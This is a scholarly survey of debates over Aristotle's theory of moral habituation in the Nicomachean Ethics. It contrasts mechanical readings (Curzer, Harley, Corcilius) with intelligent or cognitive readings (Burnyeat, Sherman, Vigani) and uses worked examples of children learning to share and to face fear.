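# Mechanical and intelligent readings of Aristotle on moral habituation

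## What Aristotle says about becoming good, and what his readers dispute

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) asks what makes a human life go well. He answers that a happy life is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and he spends much of the work describing individual virtues, such as courage, temperance, generosity and justice. He thinks nobody is born with these excellences of character, and that people acquire them through habituation (*ethismos* in Greek), a process of repeated, guided action and feeling that begins in early childhood.

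Aristotle's readers disagree about what happens in the learner during habituation. On a mechanical reading, early habituation is training that doesn't require the child to grasp reasons. Adults use pleasure and pain to get her to do the right things until she wants to do them. On an intelligent reading, the child uses her own discernment or judgement from the start. The dispute is largely about how to interpret a few short passages from the end of Book I and the opening of Book II, and some Greek words that have no close English equivalent.

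### The divided soul

In the last chapter of Book 1 (I.13), Aristotle divides the soul into an aspect that has reason and an aspect that lacks it. He thinks a student of ethics can leave open whether the two are separate, as parts of the body are, or differ only in definition, like the convex and concave sides of a curve. He then divides the non-rational aspect again. One side is responsible for nutrition and growth. It is present in embryos, is most active in sleep, and has no share in human virtue. The other side is the seat of appetite and desire, and habituation trains this side.

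Aristotle's evidence for the desiring part comes from inner conflict. Self-controlled people know what they should do and do it despite resistance, while weak-willed people know and give way. In both, reason urges the right course and something else pulls against it, much as a paralysed limb swings left when its owner means to move it right. Yet this other part can respond to reason. It obeys reason in the self-controlled person and agrees with reason on everything in the temperate or brave person. Aristotle also takes our practice of warning and exhorting people as a sign that reason can persuade it. He likens this obedience to heeding a father or a friend, and contrasts it with doing mathematics. How desire can obey without reasoning is a hard question. But reason clearly influences the "non-rational part", and Aristotle adds that one could equally well call the desiring part rational in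 a secondary sense.

Aristotle divides the virtues in the same way. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of deliberating and judging well about how to act, belongs to the intellect. Generosity and temperance belong to character, and so to the part that desires. This division is the most natural starting point for the mechanical reading, since it seems odd to use reasons to train a part that cannot reason.

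### Teaching, habit and the stone

Book 2 opens with a contrast that has encouraged that reading even more. Aristotle says that intellectual virtue comes mostly through teaching, and so takes experience and time. Virtue of character comes from habit, *ethos*, and he notes that *êthikê*, the Greek for "of character", is a slight variation on that word. He concludes that no virtue of character is in us by nature, because nothing natural can acquire a habit contrary to its nature. A stone naturally moves downwards, and nobody could train it to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Human beings are by nature receptive to the virtues and are completed by habit.

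Both sides could try to use Aristotle's example of the stone. Throwing it upward ten thousand times does not train it to rise, so habituation cannot be repetition alone. But Aristotle explains the failure by saying that nature has fixed how the stone moves. He does not say that it fails to learn because it lacks a mind, or which of our capacities makes us receptive to habituation when the stone is not.

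Aristotle then contrasts the virtues with the senses. We have sight before we use it, but we acquire the virtues by first exercising them, as we do the crafts. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just things. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why, he remarks, the crafts need teachers. Similarly, by acting in the face of danger and getting used to feeling fear or confidence, some people become cowardly and others brave. Because states of character arise from activities that resemble them, he says, what people get used to from childhood makes all the difference.

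Aristotle's remark about teachers comes a few lines after he contrasts habit with teaching, and it poses a difficulty for readers who want to separate the two sharply. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that if habituation were a mindless process with no teaching in it, enforcers would be enough and nobody would need a teacher. The argument has some force, but Aristotle's remark is about builders and musicians, and he extends it to the virtues only in general terms.

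In II.3, Aristotle says that pleasure moves us to do what is base and pain keeps us from what is noble (F. H. Peters's translation, reproduced in Standard Ebooks' *Book II*). (Virtuous people act for the sake of the noble, *kalon*, which some translators render as "fine".) He therefore agrees with Plato that a sound education trains people from their youth to find pleasure and pain in the right objects. He says pain is also useful in correction, where it works like a medicine that cures a disease by its opposite.

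Aristotle says little more than this about the process itself. Kristjánsson (2007), in *Aristotle, Emotions, and Education*, complains that it would give a moral educator with no other resources far too little to work with. The *Politics* adds a few details. Vigani recounts that Aristotle wants children to have no lessons before the age of five, only games, stories and imitation, and then to spend two years watching other children at the lessons they will later take themselves. He never describes what changes inside a child between the first act someone makes her do and the settled character she ends up with. Interpreters have to reconstruct that from remarks he made for other purposes, which is a large part of why their accounts differ so much.

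### What habituation produces

Aristotle says much more about the result. In II.4 he sets three conditions for acting virtuously, beyond doing the right thing: the agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character. In the crafts it is enough that the product is good, but a just act is done justly only if the agent meets these conditions. He adds that knowledge counts for little, while the other two conditions count for everything and come from repeatedly doing just and temperate things.

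Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, breaks these conditions down into five things a learner has to acquire: the ability to tell which acts are virtuous, an understanding of why they are, a desire to do them for their own sake, a disposition to act well, and a disposition to feel rightly. Curzer finds it easy to see how doing virtuous acts could dispose someone to do more of them. On his reading of Aristotle, teaching supplies the understanding of why acts are virtuous, and music helps to form the feelings. But he finds it mysterious how anyone comes to recognise virtuous acts or to want to do them for their own sake.

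Aristotle calls the settled condition a *hexis*, a state of character. In II.5 he argues by elimination that virtue is such a state. The soul, he says, contains feelings such as anger, capacities such as the ability to get angry, and states, which are ways of being well or badly disposed towards one's feelings. We praise or blame people for being angry in a certain way, not for simply being angry or being able to get angry, so virtue must be a state. In the next chapter he completes the definition by describing virtue as a state concerned with choice, lying in a mean relative to us, which reason determines as a person of practical wisdom would. Full virtue thus includes practical wisdom, unlike the natural virtue that children and animals can have.

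Aristotle's account of the mean as relative to us counts against reading virtue as a routine, though Peters's translation of *hexis* as "habit or trained faculty" might suggest that reading. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not necessarily prescribe six, because six may be too little for Milo, the wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The right amount of fear, anger or giving money away likewise depends on the occasion, the people and the purpose. Curzer, whom many count as the leading mechanical reader, also holds that acting virtuously by habit means repeatedly doing the right thing rather than the same thing.

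It is also hard to describe what a virtuous person practises. Makin (2013), in *Aristotelian Habits*, notes that people learn to build by building, but that the only way to say what courage disposes someone to do is to say "be courageous", which is uninformative. A routine needs a fixed pattern of behaviour to repeat, and courage does not seem to have one. Vigani adds that a self-controlled person and a virtuous person may behave identically, though the first acts against her desires and the second in line with them. If different states can produce the same behaviour, a state cannot just be a habit of behaving.

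Joe Sachs, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, goes further and calls a *hexis* "pretty much the opposite of a habit". He blames the Latin *habitus*, which translates the Greek well but misleads English readers. For Sachs, a *hexis* is an active condition in which someone holds herself steady. He contrasts it with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose class supposedly trained him to lecture from one corner of the room by smiling when he approached it and frowning when he moved away. In the story, Skinner acquired a habit without noticing, and nobody would call it part of his character.

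None of this explains how a state comes about, and the process could be much cruder than its product. Sachs himself describes the early restraint of a child's impulses as a mindless inhibition, which makes room for a character that is far from mindless. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, defends a "neo-mechanical" account on which habituation is non-rational throughout, yet aims at a cognitive state, that of someone who acts bravely out of a desire for honour and a fear of shame.

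### Four meanings of "mechanical"

The phrase "mechanical view" comes from Nancy Sherman, who argued against the view in 1989. Carron, in *Virtue Habituation and the Skill of Emotion Regulation*, explains it as the idea that a person becomes kind by acting kindly often enough, just as a person becomes a runner by running every day. According to Carron, few interpreters take this view seriously. Following Marta Jimenez, he lists as its defenders commentators from 1885, 1892 and 1951, and some more moderate successors.

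It would be strange for a view with so few friends to keep an argument going this long. Part of the explanation is that "mechanical" runs together at least four claims:

- Habituation is mindless. The learner goes through the motions without attending to them, and repetition does the work.
- Habituation is non-cognitive. It changes what the learner wants or feels without going through how things are, or how they appear, to her.
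- Habituation is non-rational. The learner neither grasps nor uses reasons, though she may well see, remember and be frightened of things.
- Habituation excludes instruction. Nobody explains to the learner what she is doing, or even labels it for her.

Suppose a father makes his four-year-old daughter hand her toy truck to a visiting boy after ten minutes, on every visit. If this training is mindless, she learns an arm movement that she hardly notices making, and she would hold out the truck even if the boy had fallen asleep. Someone who finds that incredible can still think the training is non-cognitive. On this view, the girl pays close attention to what she is doing. Giving up the truck upsets her a little less each week, and her father's smile makes up for the upset that remains, but she sees the boy exactly as she did before.

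Or she begins to see the boy differently. She notices him waiting, and keeping the truck starts to seem mean to her, although she has not reasoned about it and could not say why. This change is cognitive but does not involve reasons. She begins to use reasons when she thinks he should have a turn because she has had hers, and applies the same thought to the swing the next day.

How much the father talks does not determine whether the girl's training is cognitive or rational. He can say "that was kind" every time though she grasps no reason, or keep quiet while she works out the point of taking turns from the boy's face. So a reader may hold that her training is non-rational but full of instruction, or that it is cognitive but wordless. Non-cognitive training must also be non-rational, since grasping a reason is one way of taking something in, but non-rational training can still be cognitive.

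Vigani argues that although Aristotle treats virtue of character as an excellence of the non-rational part of the soul, it does not follow that acquiring it is non-cognitive. Carron, drawing on Jessica Moss, holds that habituation is both non-rational and cognitive. On his reading, it trains appearance (*phantasia*), the capacity by which things look good or bad, pleasant or painful to someone. He objects to Julia Annas's label "subrational" because it leaves no room for a position like his. Hampson (2022), in *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, thinks that even "non-rational" is misleading. She argues that Aristotle tells us habituation involves action and activity, but that this leaves open which psychological capacities the activity engages.

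Curzer's main concern is instruction. As Vigani describes his view, even pointing out virtuous acts to a learner counts as teaching, and so cannot be part of habituation. He relies on a passage near the end of the *Ethics* where Aristotle compares the student's soul to ground that must be prepared before it can nourish seed, since farmers prepare the soil and sow it in separate steps. Vigani replies that Aristotle expects habituation to continue through adulthood, so any teaching must at some point happen alongside it. This is a good reply about adults, but it does less to show that a four-year-old is being taught.

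### Kristjánsson's map of three readings

Kristjánsson's 2007 book sorts three influential interpreters by how far they think habituation draws on the learner's reason and whether they think pleasure or pain drives it.

| | Non-rational | First non-rational, then rational | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | | Burnyeat | Sherman |
| **Painful** | Curzer | | |

Myles Burnyeat, as Kristjánsson reads him, thinks that a child at first learns only by conditioning (training by reward and punishment, regardless of what she understands), with description and explanation added later. She learns that certain acts are noble long before she learns why, and her pleasure in doing them motivates her to continue. Curzer rejects the roles of both explanation and pleasure. He thinks learners do not yet enjoy virtuous acts and are moved by punishment and the threat of it. Sherman thinks the child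 exercises judgement from the beginning and takes pleasure in growing more capable. Otherwise, Sherman argues, it would be a mystery how a merely trained child could become an adult who reasons well about what to do.

Kristjánsson thinks all three are too extreme on pleasure and pain. Shame and emulation, the emotions typical of moral learners, are both painful, yet Aristotle also says that people who enjoy geometry become better at it. Kristjánsson is more divided on reason. He grants Sherman's point that a child who learns to avoid some acts as base must be getting better at telling acts apart. But an unreflective craftsman also learns to see fine differences in his work without ever questioning what it is for, and Kristjánsson finds no passage in which Aristotle clearly treats habituation as a critical practice. Kristjánsson (2021) shifts his emphasis somewhat in *Reason and intuition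 in Aristotle's moral psychology*, where he says that learners begin to share in reason by making their educators' advice their own.

The table is a reasonable first classification, but some of its placements are doubtful. Several of the abilities that put Sherman in the "rational" column, such as noticing mistakes and following cues, are cognitive but do not obviously involve reasons. Burnyeat's purely non-rational first stage is hard to reconcile with a passage Curzer quotes from him, in which he says the learner needs "someone around to tell you what is noble and just" and to guide them in doing it. Carron's view that habituation is non-rational but cognitive would have to go in the same column as the view that it is mindless.

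Only Curzer's classification has been openly disputed. Kristjánsson says that Curzer treats habituation as "mechanical, mindless inhibition", and Vigani calls this portrayal inaccurate. She seems right, at least about "mindless". Curzer's learners have to do the right thing in different situations. By Vigani's summary, they also take on values and standards, and become capable of shame, before any teaching starts, and a girl who is ashamed of having kept the truck must have some view of what she did.

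## Habituation as non-rational training of desire

The earliest commentary on Carron's list of mechanical readings is *The Ethics of Aristotle*, by the Victorian scholar Alexander Grant. Grant explains habituation with three of Aristotle's technical terms. A person starts with a capacity (*dunamis*) that could develop in either direction. When she acts, the activity (*energeia*) "reacts upon" the capacity and tends to reproduce itself. With enough repetition, the capacity becomes a *hexis*, a fixed tendency towards one class of acts. After enough brave acts, someone who could have become either brave or cowardly will reliably act bravely, unless circumstances prevent her.

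This explanation leaves out what the person thinks about her acts. Much the same explanation could be given of a path that gets deeper each time people walk along it, so it is understandable that later readers found it mechanical. But Grant did not think people were like machines. Elsewhere in the book he says that a machine only has a law in it, while a man has the law "both in and for himself". He also thinks that consciousness distinguishes moral action from a dormant moral capacity, just as it distinguishes waking from sleeping.

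A century later, Rosalind Hursthouse, a defender of modern virtue ethics, made a similar complaint about the Aristotle scholar Troels Engberg-Pedersen. Vigani quotes her as calling his view of habituation "the account of a mechanism, a mindless process". Hursthouse makes the two charges together, but a mechanism need not be mindless, since it can work through what a learner sees and feels.

Klaus Corcilius (2011), in *Aristotle's Definition of Non-Rational Pleasure and Pain and Desire*, starts from how any animal comes to move. The animal perceives something as pleasant or painful, and the perception prompts a desire, which Corcilius takes to be a motion of the living animal. Nature determines from birth which things will please or pain it. Habituation uses the same mechanism, but achieves by "conditioning and repetition" what nature does unaided. Through it, we come to feel pleasure or pain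 at things that used to leave us indifferent, or to enjoy things that used to pain us. A boy who hates waiting for his turn might not mind it after a year of practice and praise, and after another year he might be annoyed when anyone pushes in.

Corcilius thinks we share this mechanism with every creature that perceives, and that thought and appearance extend it without replacing it. He admits that a full account of how people acquire virtue would need qualifications, because people can be wrong about what is good for them and have much more control than other animals over how they behave.

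Corcilius's version of the mechanical reading seems much more plausible than the one its critics usually attack. It explains why Aristotle talks so much about pleasure and pain in II.3, and why repetition matters. Someone can accept that waiting is fair after hearing the argument once, but it may take her months to stop minding the wait. But Corcilius describes how a mechanism could work. Showing that Aristotle thinks children acquire virtue this way, without using reasons, requires looking at several scattered passages.

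### The argument from the texts

The argument begins with Aristotle's division of the soul. If virtue of character belongs to a part that cannot reason, reasons seem to have no place in training it. Aristotle repeats the premise when he turns from courage to temperance in Book III. *Courage and Shame* (Roochnik 2015) notes that Aristotle calls courage a virtue of the "non-rational parts". It suggests that this is why courage might have physical symptoms, much as someone who fears death turns pale.

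Even if desires themselves never reason, a child might use her reason to train them. Similarly, a patient recovering from a knee operation uses her understanding of the physiotherapist's instructions to strengthen a muscle that has no understanding itself. Defenders of the mechanical reading therefore need separate evidence that the child's reason plays no part in habituation.

What Aristotle says about children gives the mechanical reading some support. In *Politics* VII.15 he says that children have anger, wishes and appetites from birth, whereas reasoning and understanding develop as they grow. He concludes that the care of desire should come before the care of the intellect, though for the intellect's sake. In *Politics* VIII.3 he says that education must use habits before it uses reason. He is arguing that boys should go to athletic trainers first, so he may be thinking about exercise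 more than character. But the principle he states is general, and it fits what he said about desire in the previous book.

Aristotle also says in Book I of the *Politics* that a child has the deliberative part of the soul, but in an undeveloped form. In *The Fabric of Character*, Sherman (1989) takes this to support seeing the child as already developing toward full humanity. That is fair, but a developing capacity can still be too weak to guide the child much. A mechanical reader only has to claim that habituation starts before the child can use reasons, and Aristotle seems to agree with that.

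Aristotle's remarks on animals may be the best evidence for the mechanical reading. He denies that animals have reason, yet he says in *Politics* VII.13 that some of them live partly by habit as well as by nature, so he must think that habit can work without reasons. This does not show that people acquire virtue through this kind of habit alone. In the same passage, he says that people often act against their habits and their nature when reason persuades them that something else is better.

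The comparison with soil, which Curzer uses to separate habituation from teaching, comes from the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle asks there why arguments make so few people good. He answers that argument and teaching do not work on everyone, and that habits must first prepare the student's soul to enjoy and hate nobly. Someone who lives by his feelings would not listen to an argument against them, or understand it if he did.

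Aristotle's comparison of the student to soil is strong evidence that a person needs good habits before arguments can do her much good, but weaker evidence about how she acquires those habits. Soil doesn't enjoy or hate anything, whereas Aristotle expects the prepared student to enjoy and hate the right things, and says her character must already love what is noble. A defender of the intelligent reading could accept the comparison and still say that nobody comes to love the noble without some idea of what it is.

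Aristotle's most mechanical-sounding description of habituation is in *Eudemian Ethics* II.2. He explains that a thing acquires a habit when guidance that is not inborn moves it many times in a certain way, until it can act that way itself. The learner is passive for most of this description, and Aristotle doesn't mention understanding, choice, or even pleasure.

Immediately afterwards, though, Aristotle returns to the example of the stone that nobody can train to rise. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says only that nature has fixed how the stone moves, but here he says that we do not see habituation in things without a soul. Plants also have souls in Aristotle's sense, so this does not show that habituation requires a mind. But he then defines character as a quality of the part of the soul that can follow reason (editors have repaired the Greek, though the mention of following reason is secure).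 He also gives the topic only a few lines in this work, compared with almost half of Book II in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, so treating his remark about repeated movement as a complete theory of moral education would be risky.

These passages are decent evidence that habituation begins before the child can reason and works mainly on what she enjoys and dislikes. They don't show that her reason plays no part once it starts to develop. To reach that stronger conclusion, a mechanical reader has to treat habituation and teaching as separate for as long as habituation lasts.

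### Whether habituation can include instruction

Curzer tries to keep habituation and teaching apart. He objects that Burnyeat and Sherman both build instruction into habituation by letting adults tell the learner which acts are virtuous. In *Habituation and Teaching Are Obsolete*, an unpublished conference paper, Curzer (2020) says that Aristotle rules out even "simultaneous habituation and teaching". His explanation is that teaching enables learners to generalise habits they already have, but does not give them those habits.

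One of Curzer's examples is Egbert, a stingy man whose sister Henrietta wants him to become generous. She gets him to start by giving spare change to beggars. If this works, Egbert will have what Curzer calls a "micro-virtue", generosity to beggars, which won't help him be kind to his colleagues. To see what the two have in common, Egbert needs a piece of practical wisdom, which Curzer thinks he can only get from teaching.

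Another example is Gardenia, who is afraid of the jungle gym. Her father stands underneath, promises to catch her if she falls, and has her climb it about fifty times. He picks her outings carefully so that she learns to see risks correctly, feels an appropriate amount of fear, and enjoys herself enough to want to go again. He then has to do something similar with trees, bicycles, swimming and puppies, because she does not yet generalise from one to the next.

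These are believable descriptions of training, but they involve a lot of talking. "If you fall, I'll catch you" gives Gardenia a reason to be less afraid. Henrietta tells her brother that generous people lead better lives, and she plans to keep making remarks as he goes along. If even pointing out virtuous acts is teaching, as Vigani reports Curzer arguing in 2002, then Henrietta's remarks seem to be teaching too.

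He could reply with a narrower definition of teaching, and Cochran (2020) offers a good one in *Aristotle's Notion of Teaching and Its Role in His Theory*. Cochran argues that for Aristotle, to teach is to instil scientific understanding, meaning true accounts that the student can trace back to the first principles of the subject. Teaching in this sense cultivates only intellectual virtues, and habituation is the main way to produce virtues of character in the part of the soul that has appetites. Cochran concludes that readers who treat some teaching as part of habituation have misunderstood Aristotle.

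Cochran defines teaching as instilling scientific understanding, which makes the separation between teaching and habituation easier to defend but less significant. On this definition, a father who says "that was kind" is not teaching, and neither is one who explains that the other boy has been waiting. So even if Aristotle does exclude teaching from habituation, he may still allow children to hear reasons, and perhaps to understand some of them.

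Sherman cites a line in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* where, as she reads it, Aristotle says that habituation teaches right opinion about the first principles of action. She infers that acquiring virtue is "not a mindless process". But Aristotle says in that line that virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, teaches us these principles, and that reason does not. A defender of the mechanical reading could quote the same line to argue that we get our aims from something other than reason.

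Curzer's timetable has problems too. He thinks learners are ready for teaching when they have taken on certain values and can feel shame. Vigani replies that children can feel shame at about three, so a period of habituation without teaching would be short. She also points out that learners at this stage still lack virtuous habits of choice, action and feeling, as Curzer himself says. They need much more habituation, and it would be odd to postpone their teaching until they had finished it. In the 2020 paper, Curzer adds that habituation is mostly for teenagers and adults who need to replace bad habits, but by that age people have been hearing explanations for years.

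Curzer still thinks habituation involves thought, and his own words support Vigani against Kristjánsson on that point. He says that buckling a seatbelt out of routine is not habituation, because "habitual actions are chosen". He warns that comparing virtue to hammering might make it look like a mechanical habit, and prefers to compare it to cabinet-making. Someone learning to be good-tempered has to practise recognising insults, judging how serious they are and being angry for the right length of time. If Curzer's view is mechanical, it is because he leaves out instruction.

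### Harley's citizen soldier

Most mechanical accounts focus more on how habituation works than on where it ends. Harley starts with the end and asks what a learner must be like before she can benefit from lectures on ethics. Harley's opponents, whom the thesis calls "intellectualists", think that habituation engages the rational part of the soul, and that by the end the learner can tell which acts are noble and enjoys them for being noble. The learner then needs practical reason only to explain why those acts are noble. Harley thinks the intellectualists attribute too much to habituation and too little to teaching.

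The alternative comes from Aristotle's discussion of courage in III.8, where he describes five sorts of people who seem brave but are not. He considers citizen soldiers the most like the brave. They stand their ground because they want honour and would be ashamed to run. Roochnik stresses how close they come. Aristotle says that they act on account of virtue and from a desire for what is noble, but he still denies that they are truly courageous. The courageous person feels fear as reason says he should, and endures it for the sake of the noble. Nobody watching the battle could tell the two apart. Roochnik gives a similar example of a man who goes into a burning house to save people because he fears what others will say if he doesn't.

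Harley thinks habituation aims at the cognitive state of the citizen soldier, whose condition is often called civic courage. Aristotle ranks citizen soldiers above troops whose commanders force them to fight, because the troops are avoiding pain and the citizens are avoiding something shameful. On Harley's view, a learner who behaves well only to escape punishment has not reached the state at which habituation aims.

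The learner also acquires what Harley calls a nominal account of the noble. The idea comes from the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle's work on scientific knowledge. In one of his examples, someone can know that thunder is a noise in the clouds, and recognise it when she hears it, before she knows what causes it. Similarly, Harley's learner thinks of the noble as whatever is honourable. This gives her "the that", Aristotle's term for knowing that something is so, and she can get many cases right. Teaching then completes her idea of the noble by providing "the why", an explanation of what makes such acts noble.

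Harley thinks this solves the "continuity problem", the objection that non-rational habit could never grow into the judgement of a wise adult. On this account, the learner wants to do what is noble all along and gradually finds out what that is, so she doesn't have to change goals.

Aristotle connects honour with the noble. When he says that citizen soldiers desire the noble, he immediately explains that they desire honour. He also says in I.5 that people seek honour to assure themselves that they are good, and that they want sensible people to honour them for their virtue. Someone who wants that kind of honour already has a reason to ask what sensible people admire and why.

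But an intellectualist can use the same sentence about citizen soldiers. If they already desire the noble, perhaps they see something noble in standing firm and simply understand it as honour. The learner would then already have the grasp of the noble that Harley wanted to leave for later. Aristotle's explanation is too brief to settle the matter. Harley also faces a difficulty from I.5, where Aristotle says that honour depends more on the people who give it than on the person who receives it, since a city can honour cruelty. Harley's learner would need to grow up among people who mostly honour the right things, which Aristotle probably assumes.

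Courage may also be too convenient an example, because soldiers fight in front of each other, while temperance is often private. A man eating alone will win no honour by refusing a third helping, and nobody will see him take it. For Harley's account to cover this case, the man must be able to feel shame without an audience. That is possible. Roochnik draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that the observer can be an imagined person whose opinion one respects. But a man who imagines what a sensible person would think of his third helping seems to be exercising some judgement of his own.

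### Whether non-rational training must be mindless

For Aristotle, a creature can lack reason and still have a rich mental life. He thinks that animals perceive and that many of them remember, and in the opening chapter of the *Metaphysics* he says that those that can also hear are able to learn. A dog that has learned to wait for its food watches its owner's hand, remembers what happened last time and holds back when it wants to eat. Its behaviour is non-rational, because it grasps no reason for waiting, but it is not mindless.

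This weakens several common objections to the mechanical reading. Vigani argues that mindless training would need only enforcers, not teachers, but this has little force against Corcilius, whose learners have to perceive things as pleasant or painful. Her better objection is that habituation is unlikely to be wholly non-rational, because the desiring part can listen to reason and be persuaded by it. Hampson's complaint about the label "non-rational" also has some force. A child who waits her turn may be doing what the dog does, or may be thinking that the boy in front of her got there first, and the label encourages us to assume the simpler explanation.

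This matters most for Harley's account. Shame is a good candidate for a non-rational motive. In IV.9, Aristotle treats it as a feeling more than a virtue, defines it as a kind of fear of disrepute, and compares blushing with the way people turn pale when they fear death. But Harley's learner must also recognise that running away would be disgraceful and that an orderly retreat would not, even though both involve moving away from the enemy. She might learn this from many examples of praise and blame, without being able to state the difference. Or she might see that one soldier is abandoning his friends and the other isn't, and be ashamed to run for that reason. If she does, she is using a reason before she has heard any lectures on ethics, and her habituation isn't "thoroughly non-rational", as Harley claims it is.

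## Habituation as learning that an act is noble

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that habituation teaches a child which acts are noble. The child learns this by doing noble acts under guidance and coming to enjoy them. A soldier who is ashamed to abandon his friends has this sort of knowledge. He knows that running away is shameful, even if he could not explain why.

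Burnyeat shares some of the mechanical reader's suspicion of reasoning. He thinks moral philosophers overrate it, and that Aristotle stressed how gradually good habits of feeling develop in order to correct Socrates, who held that virtue is knowledge. But Burnyeat thinks habituation trains more than feelings. In a phrase that Jimenez (2019) quotes in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, he says that "practice has cognitive powers".

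### The that and the why

Burnyeat's account relies on the distinction between the that and the why, which Aristotle also draws in his theory of science. In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle gives the example of an eclipse. Someone could work out that the moon is in eclipse by noticing that a full moon is casting no shadows, though nothing visible stands in the way of its light. She doesn't know why until she learns that the earth has come between the sun and the moon. Aristotle thinks nobody can know the why before the that, but he thinks we sometimes learn both together. If we were standing on the moon, he says, we would see the earth blocking the light and would not need to investigate whether there was an eclipse or why.

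Someone who has only "the that" still knows something. As Burnyeat (1981) points out in *Aristotle on Understanding Knowledge*, Aristotle counts perception as a kind of knowledge, although perceiving a particular thing doesn't tell us why it is as it is. A person can even know all the relevant facts without knowing the explanation. Cochran illustrates Burnyeat's view with students who know that leaves are green and contain chlorophyll, but not that the chlorophyll makes them green.

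Aristotle uses the same pair of terms in I.4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he explains why students need a good upbringing before they attend lectures on what is noble and just. An inquiry has to begin from things already familiar to the student, and in ethics the starting point is "the that". If it is clear enough to her, she won't need "the why" as well. A well-brought-up student has such starting points or can easily get them. For anyone who can't, Aristotle quotes Hesiod, who says that the best man understands everything for himself, a good man listens to sound advice, and a man who does neither is useless.

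Burnyeat identifies the best man in Hesiod's verses with the person of practical wisdom, who has "the why" and can work out what to do in new circumstances. The man who takes good advice to heart has "the that" and can benefit from Aristotle's lectures.

Following the ancient commentators, Burnyeat thinks "the that" in this passage means knowledge that certain acts are noble or just. He adds that this knowledge must mostly concern particular acts in particular circumstances, since Aristotle doesn't think rules can capture what is noble. A father will often give his daughter general advice, such as "share your toys", but she also has to learn that this doesn't mean handing marbles to a baby. On Burnyeat's account, she develops from many scattered cases a general attitude that she couldn't write down as a set of rules.

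The other important passage is at the end of I.7, where Aristotle says that we shouldn't demand an explanation of everything, and that for starting points it is enough to establish "the that" (that something is so). We grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception, some "by a certain habituation", and others in other ways. The ancient commentators gave examples of the first two: we learn by induction that all human beings breathe, and by perception that fire is hot. Burnyeat infers that habituation is another way of coming to know something, and that in ethics it is how we first learn what is noble and just.

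This is probably the best single line of evidence that habituation is cognitive. Aristotle lists habituation with perception and induction as ways we grasp starting points, and he uses one verb, *theôrountai*, for all of them. But he doesn't say what "a certain habituation" is, or give an example. He has also just outlined what happiness is, so the starting point he mainly has in mind is much more general than the fairness of a particular act. Burnyeat acknowledges this, and relies on I.4 to show which starting points come from good habits.

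### How enjoyment could lead to knowledge

Suppose the girl's father tells her that it is fair to let the visiting boy have a turn with her truck. She believes him because he is her father. He then gets her to give the boy a turn on each visit, and shows her when one is due. Eventually she enjoys sharing the truck because it is fair. Burnyeat thinks that she has then discovered for herself that what her father told her is true. She could have said and believed "it's fair to share" on the first day, but she could not have meant it in the way she does now.

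Burnyeat argues that we can learn that an act is noble by learning to enjoy it. The argument starts from II.4, where Aristotle says that a virtuous person chooses virtuous acts for their own sake. Such acts are just, brave or temperate, and all of them are noble, so choosing them for their own sake means choosing them because they are just and noble. Enjoying a just act for its own sake must likewise mean enjoying its justice. Burnyeat then claims that learning to enjoy something in this way is not separate from learning that it is enjoyable and valuable in itself. So when the girl learns to enjoy the fairness of giving the boy his turn, she also learns that fairness is worth caring about.

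Learning that an act is noble may be like learning that a quartet is beautiful. Someone can believe that the quartet is beautiful because her teacher says so, but there is something about it that she won't know until she enjoys listening to it. Aristotle says something similar in X.9, where he complains that most people have no idea of what is noble and truly pleasant because they have never tasted it.

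Still, people can learn to enjoy almost anything. A boy who grows up among bullies may hear from them that it is manly to humiliate weaker boys, do it under their guidance, and come to love it. To him, the discovery would feel much like the girl's. Burnyeat can reply that only the girl has learned something, since Aristotle thinks virtuous acts are pleasant by nature and cruel ones are not. But neither child can use the pleasure to check whether the advice was good. Enjoyment seems to help the learner grasp what her elders told her without giving her independent evidence for it, so whether she learns what is noble depends largely on whether they were right.

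The girl still lacks full virtue, which requires practical wisdom, and so an understanding of why fair acts are fair and what place fairness has in a good life. Burnyeat thinks this understanding also corrects and completes her view of which acts are noble. For example, she may have learned to take turns so thoroughly that she insists on it even when the other child is ill and needs the toy more. On his reading, Aristotle's lectures are for someone who already wants to act well and enjoys doing so. They help her see what she cares about as part of a single scheme of values, which gives her new and more reflective reasons to do what she already does.

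If Burnyeat is right, habituation could be non-rational for a long time and still teach the girl something true, since she can come to know that an act is just without being able to explain why.

### Whether learners enjoy virtuous acts

Curzer describes Burnyeat's account as moral progress through pleasure, and thinks it fails because learners mostly don't enjoy acting well. They still have the wrong feelings, which is why they need habituation. For example, someone too fond of money will not enjoy giving away the right amount, and someone with too large an appetite will not enjoy eating the right amount.

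Aristotle seems to agree about the early stages. He says in X.9 that most people, especially the young, do not find it pleasant to live temperately. He concludes that the law should regulate their upbringing, since living this way won't be painful once they are used to it. Curzer points out that "not painful" is weaker than "pleasant". Even virtuous people don't always enjoy virtuous acts, as Aristotle admits when he discusses courage, which can involve wounds and death. Burnyeat himself quotes a passage from II.3 in which Aristotle says that a brave man stands his ground and delights in it, "or at least is not pained".

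Curzer also argues that a learner can enjoy an act only if it is more pleasant than painful overall. This seems too strict. The girl might miss the truck more than she enjoys being fair and still take some pleasure in being fair. Burnyeat's argument requires only that she take some pleasure in it, since that pleasure is supposed to show her that fairness is valuable.

But this defence leaves a gap in Burnyeat's account. If the pleasure is faint or absent at first, something else must keep the learner practising, and the defence does not say what. Curzer's answer is that it is mostly pain and the fear of pain. The defence also leaves unclear why practice should ever make fairness enjoyable. Burnyeat compares learning to be good with learning to enjoy skiing. Curzer replies that sports become fun as people get better at them, whereas a self-controlled person can do the right thing reliably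 for years and never like it. Burnyeat needs to explain why practice leads some people to enjoy acting well but changes only the behaviour of others.

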